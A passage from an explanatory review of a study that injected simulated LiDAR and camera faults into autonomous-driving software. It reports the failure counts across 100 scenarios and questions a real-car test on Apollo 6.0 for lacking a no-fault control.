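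Tian and colleagues required each of 100 scenarios to end safely without the fault. They then looked for fault settings that made the car collide, block another road user, break a speed limit, run a red light, or fail to reach its destination. A stop like the one in Autoware would therefore count as a failure, but only if the car drove safely in the same traffic with a working sensor.

On average, a tilted LiDAR led to failures in 95 of the 100 scenarios, a displaced one in 91, and missing beams in 61. A broken lens, the most harmful camera fault, led to failures in 34. As with MultiTest, the settings came from a search for the most harmful ones, so these numbers are not failure rates. Random settings caused fewer failures. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the results, though, since a scenario counted only if more than five settings of the fault caused a failure.

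Tian and colleagues also applied Gaussian noise to the scans, the edit most similar to SORBET's. With the same search, it caused failures in 41 of the 100 scenarios. They don't state how strong the noise was, so the result doesn't show whether errors of 2 cm would cause failures. A tilted sensor is a much larger and more persistent fault. If it points 2 degrees to one side, every scan misplaces a car 40 m ahead by 1.4 m, and using a longer history of scans can't correct the error.

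They then recreated some of the failures with a real car running Apollo 6.0, using cardboard boxes in place of vehicles and pedestrians. The car repeated an average of 82% of the selected failures with a tilted LiDAR, and 92% with strong light shining on both the camera and the LiDAR. They do not report driving the real car through the same scenes without the faults, so the road test lacks the control that makes the simulated results convincing.
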